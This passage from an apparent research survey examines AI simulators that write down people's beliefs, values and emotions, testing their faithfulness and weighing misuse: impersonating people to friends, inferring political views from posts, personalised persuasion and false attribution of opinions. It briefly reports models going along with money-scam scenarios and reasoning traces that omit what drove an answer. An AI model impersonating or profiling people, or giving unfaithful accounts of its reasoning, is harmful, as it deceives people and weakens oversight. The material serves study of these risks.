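Dana's comment was: "Half empty isn't empty. Saturday's the only day I'm not driving. Did anyone at the council ask people who work shifts?" Perhaps she mainly wants the library open on the one day she can use it. Or perhaps she mainly minds that the council decided without asking anyone. Call these explanations "access" and "consultation", and suppose that she would write a comment like this with probability 0.30 under the first and 0.27 under the second. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

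P(access | comment) = (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.53

The comment has raised the probability from 50% to 53%. If the simulator had started at 80% for access, on the assumption that people usually argue from self-interest, it would end at 82%. The value field would then mostly reflect the simulator's prior assumption about people like Dana. A judge that compares the entry with her comment can't correct this, because "libraries should be open when working people are free" and "people should have a say in decisions" both fit what she wrote.

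The two explanations make different predictions elsewhere. Suppose the council extends Saturday opening next month, again without asking anyone. Dana would complain with probability 0.1 if she cares about access and 0.6 if she cares about consultation. A simulator that has settled on one explanation will predict one of these figures, while one that keeps both in proportion will predict 0.53 × 0.1 + 0.47 × 0.6 = 0.34. If she does complain, the probability of consultation rises from 47% to 84%:

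P(consultation | both comments) = (0.47 × 0.6) / 0.34 ≈ 0.84

More text helps only if the competing explanations predict different text. Ten independent comments that each favoured access as slightly as the first would raise its probability only to 74%. Later text can reveal a lasting value but not a passing emotion. If Dana was sad for five minutes and wrote something that an irritated person might also have written, her posts next month won't show which emotion she felt.

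### What writers report about themselves

The obvious way to check the written states is to ask the writer. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study filled in six fields about their own replies, but Wu and colleagues don't report how closely HumanLM's states match these entries. Their state alignment scores use only the text of the reply. The comparison should be feasible, since participants agreed to the public release of their annotations. It would need a baseline, such as the states another participant reported for the same post, because many people react to a family quarrel in the same way.

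Other simulators learn from states that were never confirmed by the people who wrote the messages. Naous and colleagues describe the states that Gemini wrote from chat logs as "ground-truth", and their simulators' ratings correlate with Gemini's at 0.39 to 0.45. This measures agreement between two models, so their separate test against real users' ratings is the relevant one here. In their example of a simulated conversation, one of the supposedly first-person thoughts begins "The user is reporting a JSON parsing error", which is how an observer would describe it. Wang and colleagues, who trained simulators to be hard to tell from the real person, showed a teacher model the real reply and asked for reasoning that "could lead" the person to write it. The teacher can follow that instruction and still give a reason that wasn't the person's own.

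For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected thoughts from the writers themselves. They had 1,058 people chat with an AI model about tasks they chose and privately note why they sent each message and how they reacted to each answer. The participants wrote 10,174 notes. In one example, someone asks for help preparing for a trip. In their notes, they write that they are anxious about having little experience of international travel, and that they find the answer generic because it overlooks the conference they are going to. In their next message, they only ask for a structured breakdown.

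Jin and colleagues found that leading models struggled to infer such thoughts from the conversation. Giving a model the real thoughts improved its predictions of user behaviour by 41.7% in relative terms. That is good evidence that people's reported states contain information their messages lack, though a reaction written just before the next message can nearly state what that message will say. The users' reasons in MIMESIS's training data also come from these notes, but Phan and colleagues tested how the simulator behaves, not whether the thoughts it writes match those of new users.

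*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) compared the emotions that models inferred with those that people reported. Eleven people held 200 conversations with AI models and tagged the moments when their mood shifted, using 20 emotion words. Eleven other models then read each conversation turn by turn and predicted the tags. The best score for exact matches was 0.141, on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With partial credit for similar emotions, such as "nervous" for "jittery", the best score was 0.278. Exact matching is harsh when participants could tag several emotions or none, and 11 people is a small sample. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the low scores don't come only from old models.

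*AttuneBench* also reports that models' rankings on recognising emotions were largely unrelated to their rankings on predicting which of several answers the participant would prefer. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the preferred answer of a pair 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and no other model did better. But when a participant had rated a conversation poorly, the model almost never identified what had felt wrong.

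Human readers aren't a reliable substitute for the writer either. In Li and colleagues' study of social media posts, which used the same kind of measure, readers of the same age group, gender and race as the author scored 0.32 for recognising the author's emotions, other readers scored 0.28, and the models scored 0.40. The models also generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did, so agreement between a simulator and a judge model is weak evidence that either is right about the author.

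Self-reports can be wrong too, so it makes sense to treat them as further evidence, not as the answer. Suppose the council asks Dana why she objected, and she says that nobody had asked people like her. She might say this with probability 0.8 if consultation was her real reason, and with probability 0.3 if access was, because a principle sounds better than a personal inconvenience. Her answer raises the probability of consultation from 47% to 71%, which makes it much more informative than her comment, but it doesn't settle what her reason was.

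### Does the model use what it wrote?

Andreas gives a theoretical reason to expect the states a model writes to be partly accurate. He argues that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of a writer's beliefs and goals, which influence the words that follow. The small network trained on text by three kinds of author behaved this way.

In that experiment, though, Andreas had invented the authors and knew the right answer, and there were only three possibilities. The argument is also about the numbers inside a model. A written state is text the model produces, and it may not match what those numbers represent.

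Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions: the trace must be sufficient (it determines the answer), complete (it captures everything in the prompt that is relevant to the answer) and necessary (changing it changes the answer). In a typical failure, someone adds a misleading hint to a question, and the model switches to the hinted answer while its trace stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. A simulator might similarly derive Dana's opinion from the words "bus driver" and then write a trace about public services, even though that reasoning played no part in the opinion.

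A simulator's written states must be necessary to the reply if they are to explain it, but they needn't be complete, since the reply is also supposed to depend directly on the profile and the context. Research on other kinds of task gives reasons to doubt that they are necessary. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested nine open-weight models on seven reasoning benchmarks and found that models often settled on an answer well before the trace reached it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that the steps after a model has committed to an answer have little effect on that answer. A trace can still improve accuracy overall, even if much of it has little effect on the answer.

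*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs them to perform well. It isn't clear that a model needs a trace to write a comment. Wu and colleagues trained two models with rewards for replies alone. The one that wrote a trace averaged 10.4 on response alignment, and the one that didn't averaged 10.3. The model with a trace scored higher on the Reddit data (23.8 against 18.2) and lower on the chatbot messages. HumanLM may rely more on its traces because it was trained on states, but there is no published score for HumanLM without a trace.

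A developer can't just ask the model, either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether models acknowledge the influence of what is in their traces and found that they don't.

### Changing one field and running it again

The direct test is an experiment on the trace:

1. The simulator writes its states and a reply.
2. The researcher changes one entry, such as the stance, and leaves everything before it alone.
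3. The simulator writes everything after the change again.
4. The researcher repeats this for many people and posts, and checks whether the replies changed as they should.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) writes the new answer as

a* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, …, s*ₙ)

where q is the prompt, s′ₖ is the changed step, and the later steps with a star are new. Letting the later steps change gives the total effect of the edit. If a new stance also leads to a new emotion, the effect includes both. To isolate the stance, the researcher would have to hold the later entries fixed.

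Reversing Dana's stance should reverse her side in the argument. Changing her irritation to sadness should alter the tone but not the side, and rewording "strongly disagrees" as "is firmly against" should alter neither. Suppose 90 of 100 simulated replies oppose the closure. If that number falls to 20 when the stance is reversed but only to 88 when it is reworded, the replies depend on the stance. If reversing the stance only lowers the number to 85, the model is relying on the profile and the post instead. Wu and colleagues print three traces whose states reappear in the replies, but this would happen in either case.

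A closely related experiment shows why the researcher should also check what ought to stay the same. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, described a user to a model, changed only the user's attitude to risk, and asked which of two phone cases the user would pick, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. For two options, their measure of unwanted change is

| P(tangerine | likes risk) − P(tangerine | avoids risk) |

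and they counted anything above 0.15 as a shift. If the probabilities were 0.70 and 0.50, for example, the difference of 0.20 would count.

In each of five open-weight models, at most 3.6% of the 477 test cases shifted when the description included a definite preference on the unrelated attribute, such as muted colours. When it included a statement that the user had no such preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% shifted, depending on the model. The models could correctly report the lack of preference and still change the choice. In simulated investment decisions, colour labels on the brochures changed the estimated effect of risk attitude by 25.5 percentage points. Ren and colleagues reduced the drift by 72% to 88% by stopping the model from attending to the risk description while it compared the options, but this also weakened the effect they wanted.

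This suggests that "no particular emotion" is a much weaker instruction than "mild irritation at the council". If a researcher reverses Dana's stance but keeps the emotion field neutral, the emotion in the reply may change too, and the researcher may then attribute both changes to the stance.

### Stated beliefs and simulated behaviour

Models that play a role don't reliably act on the beliefs they state. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Trust Game, in which a player with $10 decides how much to send to a second player, who receives triple that amount and chooses how much to return. The researchers asked three models how traits such as age, education and openness would affect the amount sent. They then had each model play 50 invented people and checked whether the amounts sent followed the order it had predicted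 for each trait.

When the models predicted dollar amounts, the median correlation across nine traits was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.00 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three got the order for openness exactly right, but their estimates of the share of variation it explained were off by more than 50 percentage points. For education, all three correlations were negative. Including a model's own stated beliefs in the role-play prompt improved consistency for some models, while imposing different beliefs tended to reduce it. The models date from 2024, and the beliefs concern groups of people, not one character's view of the world. But a trace that reasons "a parent like this would side with the poster" relies on the same sort of belief.

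Values show a similar gap. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models chose between actions under two instructions, either to pick the option that best fitted a given value or to answer as someone who strongly holds that value. They were less accurate when playing the person, by up to 10% even in scenarios where they had already identified the right option. A correct entry in the value field therefore doesn't guarantee a reply that follows from it.

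The gap can also widen during a conversation. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had five models play students with different levels of ADHD-related behaviour, such as losing focus or acting on impulse. After every three turns, the simulated student filled in a questionnaire about itself, and three language models rated the same characteristics from the conversation alone. Both scores ran from 0 to 36. For students with the high level, the self-reports moved by 0.1 points over nine turns of open conversation, while the raters' scores fell by 4.0. When fixed questions kept returning to lessons, group work and homework, the raters' scores fell by 0.1.

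Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the later turns of an open chat may offer fewer occasions to show inattention, so the falling ratings don't prove that the model lost the role. Still, the result means that asking a simulator about its state isn't an adequate check on its behaviour. Simulated students whose only instruction was "You are a student" rated themselves at 18.2 on average, the same as those with the moderate level, but observers who read their accounts of a school day gave them 4.4. The study compares simulations with their instructions and not with real students, so even the scores that stayed stable could be inaccurate.

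### Do the answers fit together like a person's?

If a twin had something like a person's states, its answers to different questions should also correlate in the way people's do. Zhang and Ma (2026) tested this in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, using the methods psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in two groups. One requirement is that the questions group into the same traits, so that "is talkative" goes with "is outgoing" in both groups. A stricter requirement, metric invariance, is that each question is as strongly related to its trait in one group as in the other.

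The twins often met the first requirement, at least in part. On one personality questionnaire, no set of twins met the stricter one, and more than half of the questions contributed differently than they did in people. On a second questionnaire, fewer than half did. Richer profiles made the twins' answers more accurate but did not make the structure fully match. Dana and her twin could therefore get the same openness score from different combinations of answers, and a researcher who treats the two scores as the same trait may apply conclusions about the model to people.

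The twins also lacked many ordinary human errors. The underlying human data contained 16 effects from classic experiments on judgement, and each of the six models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. In one task, an irrelevant number should pull people's guesses about how many African countries there are, but several models nearly always gave the correct answer, 54. In a vaccine scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse, five of the models refused less than 10% of the time. People's answers in these tasks depend on what they don't know and on how little time they spend thinking, and beliefs, values and emotions written in a prompt don't seem to recreate those limits. Most of the models could also identify the date and events of a pandemic survey they were answering, but this information barely changed their accuracy.

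### When a control is enough

*Mind2Dialogue* avoids the question of truth by treating its state fields as controls. Its users are invented, so the states can't misdescribe a real person's mind. The states can still be useful. All three models trained on the simulated conversations became better at following users' preferences, by 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points in one test. The gains in reasoning about people's beliefs were less consistent, and one model got worse on one of the two benchmarks.

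This is a good defence when the simulator is used to train assistants, to test them on confused or impatient users, or to give clinicians varied patients to practise on. For these uses, the states don't have to be true of anyone, but they do have to drive the simulated behaviour, so a developer should still run the one-field test. Forecasting replies doesn't require true states either. If a simulator's forecasts keep matching what people later write, a council can use them to estimate how many complaints to expect, even if those people don't hold the beliefs in the traces.

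A control isn't enough when someone wants to act on the reason. If Dana objects because of access, the council could win her over by opening on Saturday mornings. If she objects because nobody asked, that concession might annoy her further, and a meeting with shift workers would help more. Her comment supports both explanations almost equally, so the simulator's advice would depend on which one it happened to generate. The council could ask Dana in a single message.

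## How can a description of someone's mind be misused?

The council can ask Dana for her reasons, but someone who wants to deceive or manipulate her would prefer to work them out without her knowledge. A fraudster could use a description of her mind to write to her sister in her name. A campaign could use it to guess how she votes, or to test messages on a simulated Dana before contacting the real one. Anyone could quote the simulated replies as Dana's own words. Each of these harms depends on different fields of the description, and some don't require an accurate simulator.

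### Passing as someone to their friends

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pass as specific people to those who know them. The 114 participants chatted by text for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, then judged which it was. The models imitated 12 people, and the topics included pineapple on pizza and favourite holidays.

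| Who was writing | Share of conversations judged human |
|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on the person's messages, with a memory of their past | 44.4% |
| The same model without the memory | 42.1% |
| The same model with the memory, trained on only 500 examples | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a sample chat and the memory | 25.0% |
| o1, prompted in the same way | 12.5% |
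| GPT-4o, prompted in the same way | 5.4% |

Participants recognised the real person as human in 70.5% of conversations, so the best imitation should be compared with that figure, not with 100%. By that standard it was good enough to worry about, especially as the participants knew they might be talking to a machine, while a relative who gets an unexpected message usually doesn't suspect one.

A small model trained on someone's messages did better than much stronger models that had only a prompt. Too much enthusiasm was the main sign that a reply came from a prompted model. The prompted models date from 2024, so current ones may have narrowed the gap. Adding memory raised the pass rate by only 2.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error, but it made the model more convincing on questions about the person's life.

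Even friends and siblings struggled to tell the model from the person if they rarely texted them. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't help. The most reliable check was to ask about something current, such as where the person was or what had just happened in a match, although a model with access to the news or the person's calendar might pass it. All the models Shi and colleagues tested eventually went along with scenarios that involved asking for money under false pretences.

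*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested an impersonator of its lead author, built from ten years of his private messages. His friends chatted with two players at once and tried to pick out the real one. They chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds against another friend imitating him, and in 7 of 20 against the author himself. It is easy to read too much into these results, because both are consistent with random guessing and they concern one person and a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, that is no longer available. A more telling result is that only 6 of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, even when asked directly.

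The interviews in this study are the best evidence on which fields matter for impersonation. In an earlier round of games with only human players, people mostly recognised a friend by word choice, typing habits, and signs of diligence or sociability, and rarely mentioned values and preferences. A short impersonation therefore depends mainly on how someone writes. HumanLM's communication field deliberately leaves out vocabulary and emojis, so an impersonator would get more use from the person's old messages than from the six fields.

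But the system's mistakes suggest that states could help. Friends noticed that it overused the author's favourite emojis and phrases, and that it didn't argue back, as the author would have, when somebody called it incompetent. A system that inferred the author's stance and goal at that moment might have argued. Wellyanto and colleagues didn't test this, and they point out that their prompt, which told the model to stay on topic, may have discouraged disagreement.

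### Imitating a writer on the page

Longer texts give a reader or a program more to check. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six models available in January 2026 to write product reviews in the style of 100 Amazon reviewers, with three real reviews as examples. They counted an imitation as successful if a program that compares writing styles rated it as similar to the real reviews as two texts by the same author usually are. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, and the other five models between 0% and 2.5%.

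Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Under each of two prompts, its reviews contained about 700 sentences copied word for word from the examples, while the human reviewers repeated only 58 sentences between two sets of their own reviews. An explicit instruction not to copy made almost no difference. A second program, trained on reviews from all six models and from people, correctly identified the human ones more than 95% of the time.

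These results are reassuring about long texts, especially because Gupta and Ishihara chose the reviewers whose style varied least, and those reviewers turned out to be the easiest to imitate. But each review was about 700 words long, while a text message asking for money might be 20, which gives a detector much less text to analyze. The test also measures whether a program can detect the imitation, and a victim won't usually run one.

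How well a model can imitate someone also depends on the type of writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025), models imitated more than 400 everyday writers from five samples each. A program that judges whether two texts have the same author accepted about 96% of the imitated emails but only about 20% of the imitated blog posts. The email figure is less alarming than it looks, because the program accepted 85% of emails even when the model had seen no samples and worked from a summary of the content. In every setting, a commercial detector flagged at least 45% of the imitations as AI-written. Ten samples worked little better than two, so someone who has posted only a few times isn't much safer than someone who posts every day.

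There is fairly good evidence that a model can pass as a particular person in a short chat, though it comes mostly from young, technically skilled participants. For long texts, the evidence suggests that models can't do this, at least when they work from a prompt. HumanLM would be a poor impersonator, since few of its conversations passed as natural in Gul and colleagues' test.

### What ordinary posts reveal

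A simulator that fills in the six fields for a real person has to infer things the person may never have chosen to disclose. The belief, value, stance and emotion fields are the sensitive ones. For example, "distrusts the government" is a political view, and "deep sadness about losing her job" concerns someone's health and finances as well as her mood.

The best-known early study, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), looked at simpler facts. It gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status. The best result was about 85% correct, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. When one user complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", GPT-4 inferred that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. Tools that remove personal details from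 text didn't prevent such inferences, because they left local expressions like this one in place.

The 85% accuracy figure covers only attributes that a careful human reader could also find, so it doesn't mean that a model can discover 85% of the private facts about anybody. Because Staab and colleagues had no access to the users' real details, they labelled the profiles themselves by reading the comments and, where necessary, searching the internet. They found enough evidence for 1,184 of a possible 4,160 labels (520 profiles × 8 attributes), or 28%. Language models have lowered the price of this kind of profiling, which had previously kept anyone from doing it to thousands of people at once.

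The eight attributes did not include beliefs, values or emotions. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) extended the question to politics by asking GPT-4o and a small Llama model whether people were Republicans or Democrats, using their posts on other subjects. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall; random guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.80 from a Reddit user's non-political comments and 0.83 from political ones. On the debating site Debate.org, where users had stated their party, it scored 0.69 from non-political arguments and 0.75 from political ones.

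Religion, economics, science and health revealed the most, and sport, music and fashion the least. The models also relied on cultural references, such as Taylor Swift or Tesla, that have become associated with one side. A single text was weak evidence, with a score of 0.61 for non-political Reddit comments. Combining a user's texts and counting only those about which the model was most confident raised the score to 0.80, so a person who is careful in each post can still reveal a lot across fifty of them.

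The Reddit figure probably overstates the danger for most people. Lee and colleagues had no stated party for these users, so they chose people whose comments were popular in a forum for conservatives or in one for Democrats. These people are likely to be clearer partisans than most. The sample was also split about evenly between the two sides, so errors look less common than they would be in a search for a small group.

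Suppose that a model correctly classifies 80% of the people in a group and 80% of the people outside it, and that someone uses it on a town forum to find the 10% of members who belong to a small political movement. The share of flagged people who really belong to it is:

P(member | flagged) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

So about seven in ten people on the resulting list would be there by mistake. A campaign sending leaflets could tolerate that waste, but if an employer or a government used the list to punish people for holding the view, most of the victims would never have held it, and those who did would be at risk as well.

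Language models can infer other sensitive facts too. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a system that profiled Reddit users with GPT-4. It classified 56% of the attributes it inferred as sensitive personal information, and the rest as information that could help identify someone. Private messages also expose people other than the person being simulated. In the archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used, that person had sent only 39% of the messages. The others came from or involved 2,949 people, whose beliefs and feelings a model could infer just as easily.

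HumanLM's rules for profiles forbid guessing at demographics but always require a list of values, which are easier to misuse. A profile can therefore leave Dana's age blank but record her politics.

Inferences about feelings are much less reliable, as Ding and colleagues' study of adolescents' messages and *AttuneBench* showed. The evidence is therefore strong for basic facts, fairly strong for party politics, and weak for emotions. The emotion field can still do harm, because someone who reads "feels isolated" in a file can't tell that the entry is close to a guess.

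### Trying out messages on a simulated target

Knowing someone's stance, values and emotions helps a persuader work out what might move them. The persuader can give this information to the model that writes the message, or test several messages on a simulation of the person and send the one that works best. Most of the evidence is about the first method.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no such facts. Without them, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people.

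Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK, and personalisation increased the change in people's opinions by less than one percentage point on average. The way developers had trained and prompted the models mattered far more.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because they come from different comparisons. The 81% figure comes from comparing a personalised model with a human, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 has over people even without personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without personal information, which isolates its effect. A large change in odds can also be a moderate change in probability. If a participant had a one in three chance of moving towards a human opponent's side, the odds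 would be 0.5. An 81% increase would raise the odds to 0.905 and the probability to 0.905 / 1.905 = 47.5%, a gain of about 14 percentage points. This is a gain in the chance of moving at all, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people moved.

The smaller study's estimate of 81% is also less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 161%. The true benefit of personalisation is probably closer to the larger study's estimate, at least for political issues and the kind of information these experiments used. A model may also need less background information about someone in a conversation, since people tend to explain their objections as they argue.

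Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge an opinion and mark the comments that changed their mind. The researchers presented their accounts as ordinary users and gave some of them painful personal histories, including one as a victim of rape. For some comments, another model first inferred the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their earlier posts.

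The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, and after strong protests the researchers decided not to publish the results. According to their draft, personalised comments changed the poster's mind 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, both several times the rate for human commenters. The draft never went through review, and the comments' invented life stories may explain some of their success. But the small difference between the two rates agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues, and the inferred profiles, which violated people's privacy, apparently added almost nothing to the persuasion.

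None of these experiments tested whether rehearsing on a simulated individual makes a message more persuasive. A rough calculation shows what it would take. Suppose that a simulator scores several messages, that the scores correlate at r with the target's real reactions, and that both are normally distributed. On average, the message with the best score will then beat a randomly chosen one by

expected gain = r × mₙ × σ

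where σ is the standard deviation of the target's real reactions to the messages, and mₙ is the average highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.16 for 5 messages and 2.51 for 100. With a correlation of 0.2, the gain is 0.23σ for 5 messages and 0.50σ for 100. Writing another hundred messages costs almost nothing, so a persuader can get some benefit from a fairly poor simulator.

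However, the gain is zero if the correlation is zero. The correlation was roughly zero when Pohl and colleagues had models rank comments, also from r/changemyview, by how convincing particular people would find them. Rehearsal can even mislead the persuader if the simulated target is too receptive, as Chen's simulated customers were.

A simulator may be more useful for choosing whom to contact, which requires ranking people by how they would react to one message rather than ranking messages for one person. If the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins also held for receptiveness to a message, the tenth of people with the highest predicted receptiveness would average 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations above the mean in actual receptiveness. A scammer who can contact only a limited number of people would find that worthwhile. The main danger of simulated targets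 may therefore be that they help someone find vulnerable people, which is a more immediate prospect than writing the perfect message for each of them.

### Opinions the person never held

False attribution means treating a simulated opinion as the person's own. The other harms mostly get worse as simulators improve, but this one can happen with a bad simulator too. It may be deliberate, as when someone posts a racist remark in Dana's style under her name. It may also be accidental, as when an official reads simulated replies to a proposal and writes "residents such as Dana oppose this" in a report. Six months later, nobody may remember that the claim came from a simulation.

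Stance is the most dangerous field here because it is the easiest to quote. Beliefs and values come next, since "thinks officials never listen" reads like a fact about someone's character. For a single simulated opinion, the expected harm is roughly

expected harm = P(wrong) × P(believed, if wrong) × cost to the person

In an invented example, a crude simulator is wrong 60% of the time, but its mistakes are so clumsy that people believe only 10% of them, so 6% of its replies are both wrong and believed. A fluent simulator is wrong 40% of the time and people believe 80% of its mistakes, which raises the share to 32%. For an excellent simulator that is wrong 5% of the time and has 90% of its mistakes believed, the share is 4.5%. The risk is highest for the fluent simulator in the middle because it is still often wrong and people believe most of its mistakes.

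Current simulators are probably in that middle range. The fine-tuned models that Wu and colleagues tested, and some of those in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, copied people's style but often got the content wrong. A reply that imitates Dana's short sentences and pointed questions could easily persuade a reader that she supports the Saturday closure.

Simulated replies can mislead strangers more easily than people who know the person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built five simulators from one volunteer's private messages. They asked seven acquaintances, and five strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer, to rank the real and simulated answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's own. Acquaintances ranked the real answer first more often than any simulator's answer. Strangers preferred one simulator's answers to the real ones,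 by a margin unlikely to be due to chance if each ranking is treated as independent.

That assumption is doubtful with only five strangers, and one volunteer can't represent everyone. But the pattern matters because strangers are usually the ones who act on such opinions. A friend who saw Dana's supposed support for the closure might call her to ask what happened, but a journalist, recruiter or council official probably wouldn't.

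People can also imitate someone's writing style to deceive others without AI. Gupta and Ishihara cite the British cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in the victims' style to mislead the police. The victims couldn't contradict the messages, just as dead people can't contradict the simulations their relatives keep of them. Gupta and Ishihara also warn that someone could spread disinformation in a living person's style and leave that person to take the blame.

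None of these studies measures how often false attribution happens or how much damage it does. There is good evidence that simulators make plausible mistakes but little evidence that strangers believe them, and how people then use a false quotation is still a matter of judgement. A more accurate simulator wouldn't fully solve the problem, because correctly predicting what someone would say doesn't mean they said it. If Dana would have opposed the closure but chose to keep quiet, publishing her "opinion" takes that choice away from her.

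### Do written states add to the risk?

Anyone with Dana's old messages and a good model can infer her states in seconds. Writing those states down makes almost no difference for impersonation, because inferred states add no new evidence about her. The systems that fooled people's friends used real messages and memories, and nobody has shown that adding explicit states would make them more convincing.

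Dividing a description into fields such as emotion and belief makes it easier to use for targeting. Someone looking for anxious people among 10,000 residents can't read all their messages, and prose profiles are awkward to sort, but a file with an emotion field for each resident can be searched easily. Such a file is also easier to pass on. A company that refuses to hand over private messages might still sell a table of "attitudes", and the buyer would get the conclusions without the evidence needed to check them. The format also makes false attribution more likely, because a clean entry under "belief" looks more certain than the ambiguous comment it was based on.

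Separate fields also let someone steer a simulation. A persuader could keep Dana's stance, change her emotion to fear and see which arguments then work. The added risk may be smaller than it appears, because changing one field can also alter unrelated choices, as it did in Ren and colleagues' experiments. The simulated Dana might therefore react to fear in ways that the real Dana would not.

The same features make misuse easier to find. An auditor can search written states for religion or mental health, and can see whether a campaign selected people because they were lonely. Dana can also object to "distrusts the council" if she reads it. Both are much harder with a model trained on someone's messages, because its parameters may encode the same inferences without their appearing anywhere as text.

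This advantage depends on the states accurately recording what the system used. If they don't, the system may have used sensitive information that an auditor won't find in them. An operator could also delete the states after use to hide what they contained.

A direct test would give two groups the same people's messages, and give one group the inferred states as well. Both groups would try to pick out the people most likely to respond to an appeal, and a third group would try to detect what they had done. The studies described here don't include such a comparison, so the size of the added risk is unknown. It is probably small when the messages are already public and the target is one person. It is larger when the messages are private or the file covers a whole town. Dana would then be one of thousands of people in the file, and she could correct her entry only if someone told her it existed.

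## What do consent, law and design do to limit misuse?

HumanLM uses profiles of about 21,000 people, most of whom probably don't know that the profiles exist. Wu and colleagues had Claude write them from public comments and book reviews and from the Enron emails. (They also used chatbot conversations, but without profiles, because those data don't identify users precisely enough.)

### What people agreed to

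Wu and colleagues report asking for consent only in their user study. Participants had to agree to the release of their text in a public dataset and were told to leave out anything that could identify them. The Enron employees had the least choice of anyone in the data, because they wrote their emails to one another at work and a US regulator published them in 2003 after investigating the company.

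Wu and colleagues state that they de-identified the public data, but each example keeps a timestamp, a post ID and a user ID, and the profiles quote people's own words. If the post IDs are the platforms' own, anyone can use them to find the original threads. Even without them, searching for a distinctive quotation may turn up the original post. The user ID also links all of one person's comments, so anyone who recognises the person in one comment can read the rest. Building a profile of an individual requires this link, which limits how anonymous the data can be.

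Posting a comment in public doesn't settle what others may do with it. Wellyanto and colleagues, who built an impersonator from private messages, use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's principle of contextual integrity, which holds that information should move only in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. Sending a message to a friend doesn't imply consent to store it elsewhere or train a model on it.

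The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to a public forum. Dana accepted that neighbours would read her comment, argue with it and perhaps quote it, but she didn't agree to have her values listed or new sentences written in her style. Two studies that simulate users of X, one by Schwager and colleagues and the other *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), acknowledge that those users hadn't explicitly consented to having a model replicate how they communicate.

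Some developers rely on consent that other researchers obtained. Zhou and colleagues trained OSim only on public datasets whose licences allow further research, and they followed the terms of the original studies for data from human participants. That is a reasonable minimum, but someone who agreed to rate chatbot answers may not have expected their data to be used to train a model that simulates people.

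Park and colleagues came much closer to getting consent for what they did. Their 1,052 participants gave informed consent under a protocol approved by Stanford's ethics board, knew that the interviewer was an AI, and received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. The consent terms allow only academic research. Park and colleagues haven't released the interviews or the simulations built from them, though other academics can apply for the de-identified survey answers.

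At $60 per person, this approach would cost about $1.6 million for the 26,000 people in HumanLM's benchmark. Participants also can't consent for the people they talk about. One interview question asks about arrests of "loved ones, family members, friends, or themselves", so a transcript may record a brother's arrest without his knowledge.

### Guesses about beliefs under data protection law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to public comments as well as private ones. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests, behaviour, health or personal preferences. Filling in the six fields for Dana fits this definition closely. Profiling is permitted only with a legal basis, such as Dana's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs her own interests.

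Article 9 is stricter and prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", and some research with safeguards set out in law.

Article 9's prohibition matters for written states because it also covers inferences. In case C-184/20 (2022), a Lithuanian authority wanted to publish officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names. The EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 applies because a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 ruling on Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A simulator's wrong guess about Dana's politics can therefore fall under Article 9.

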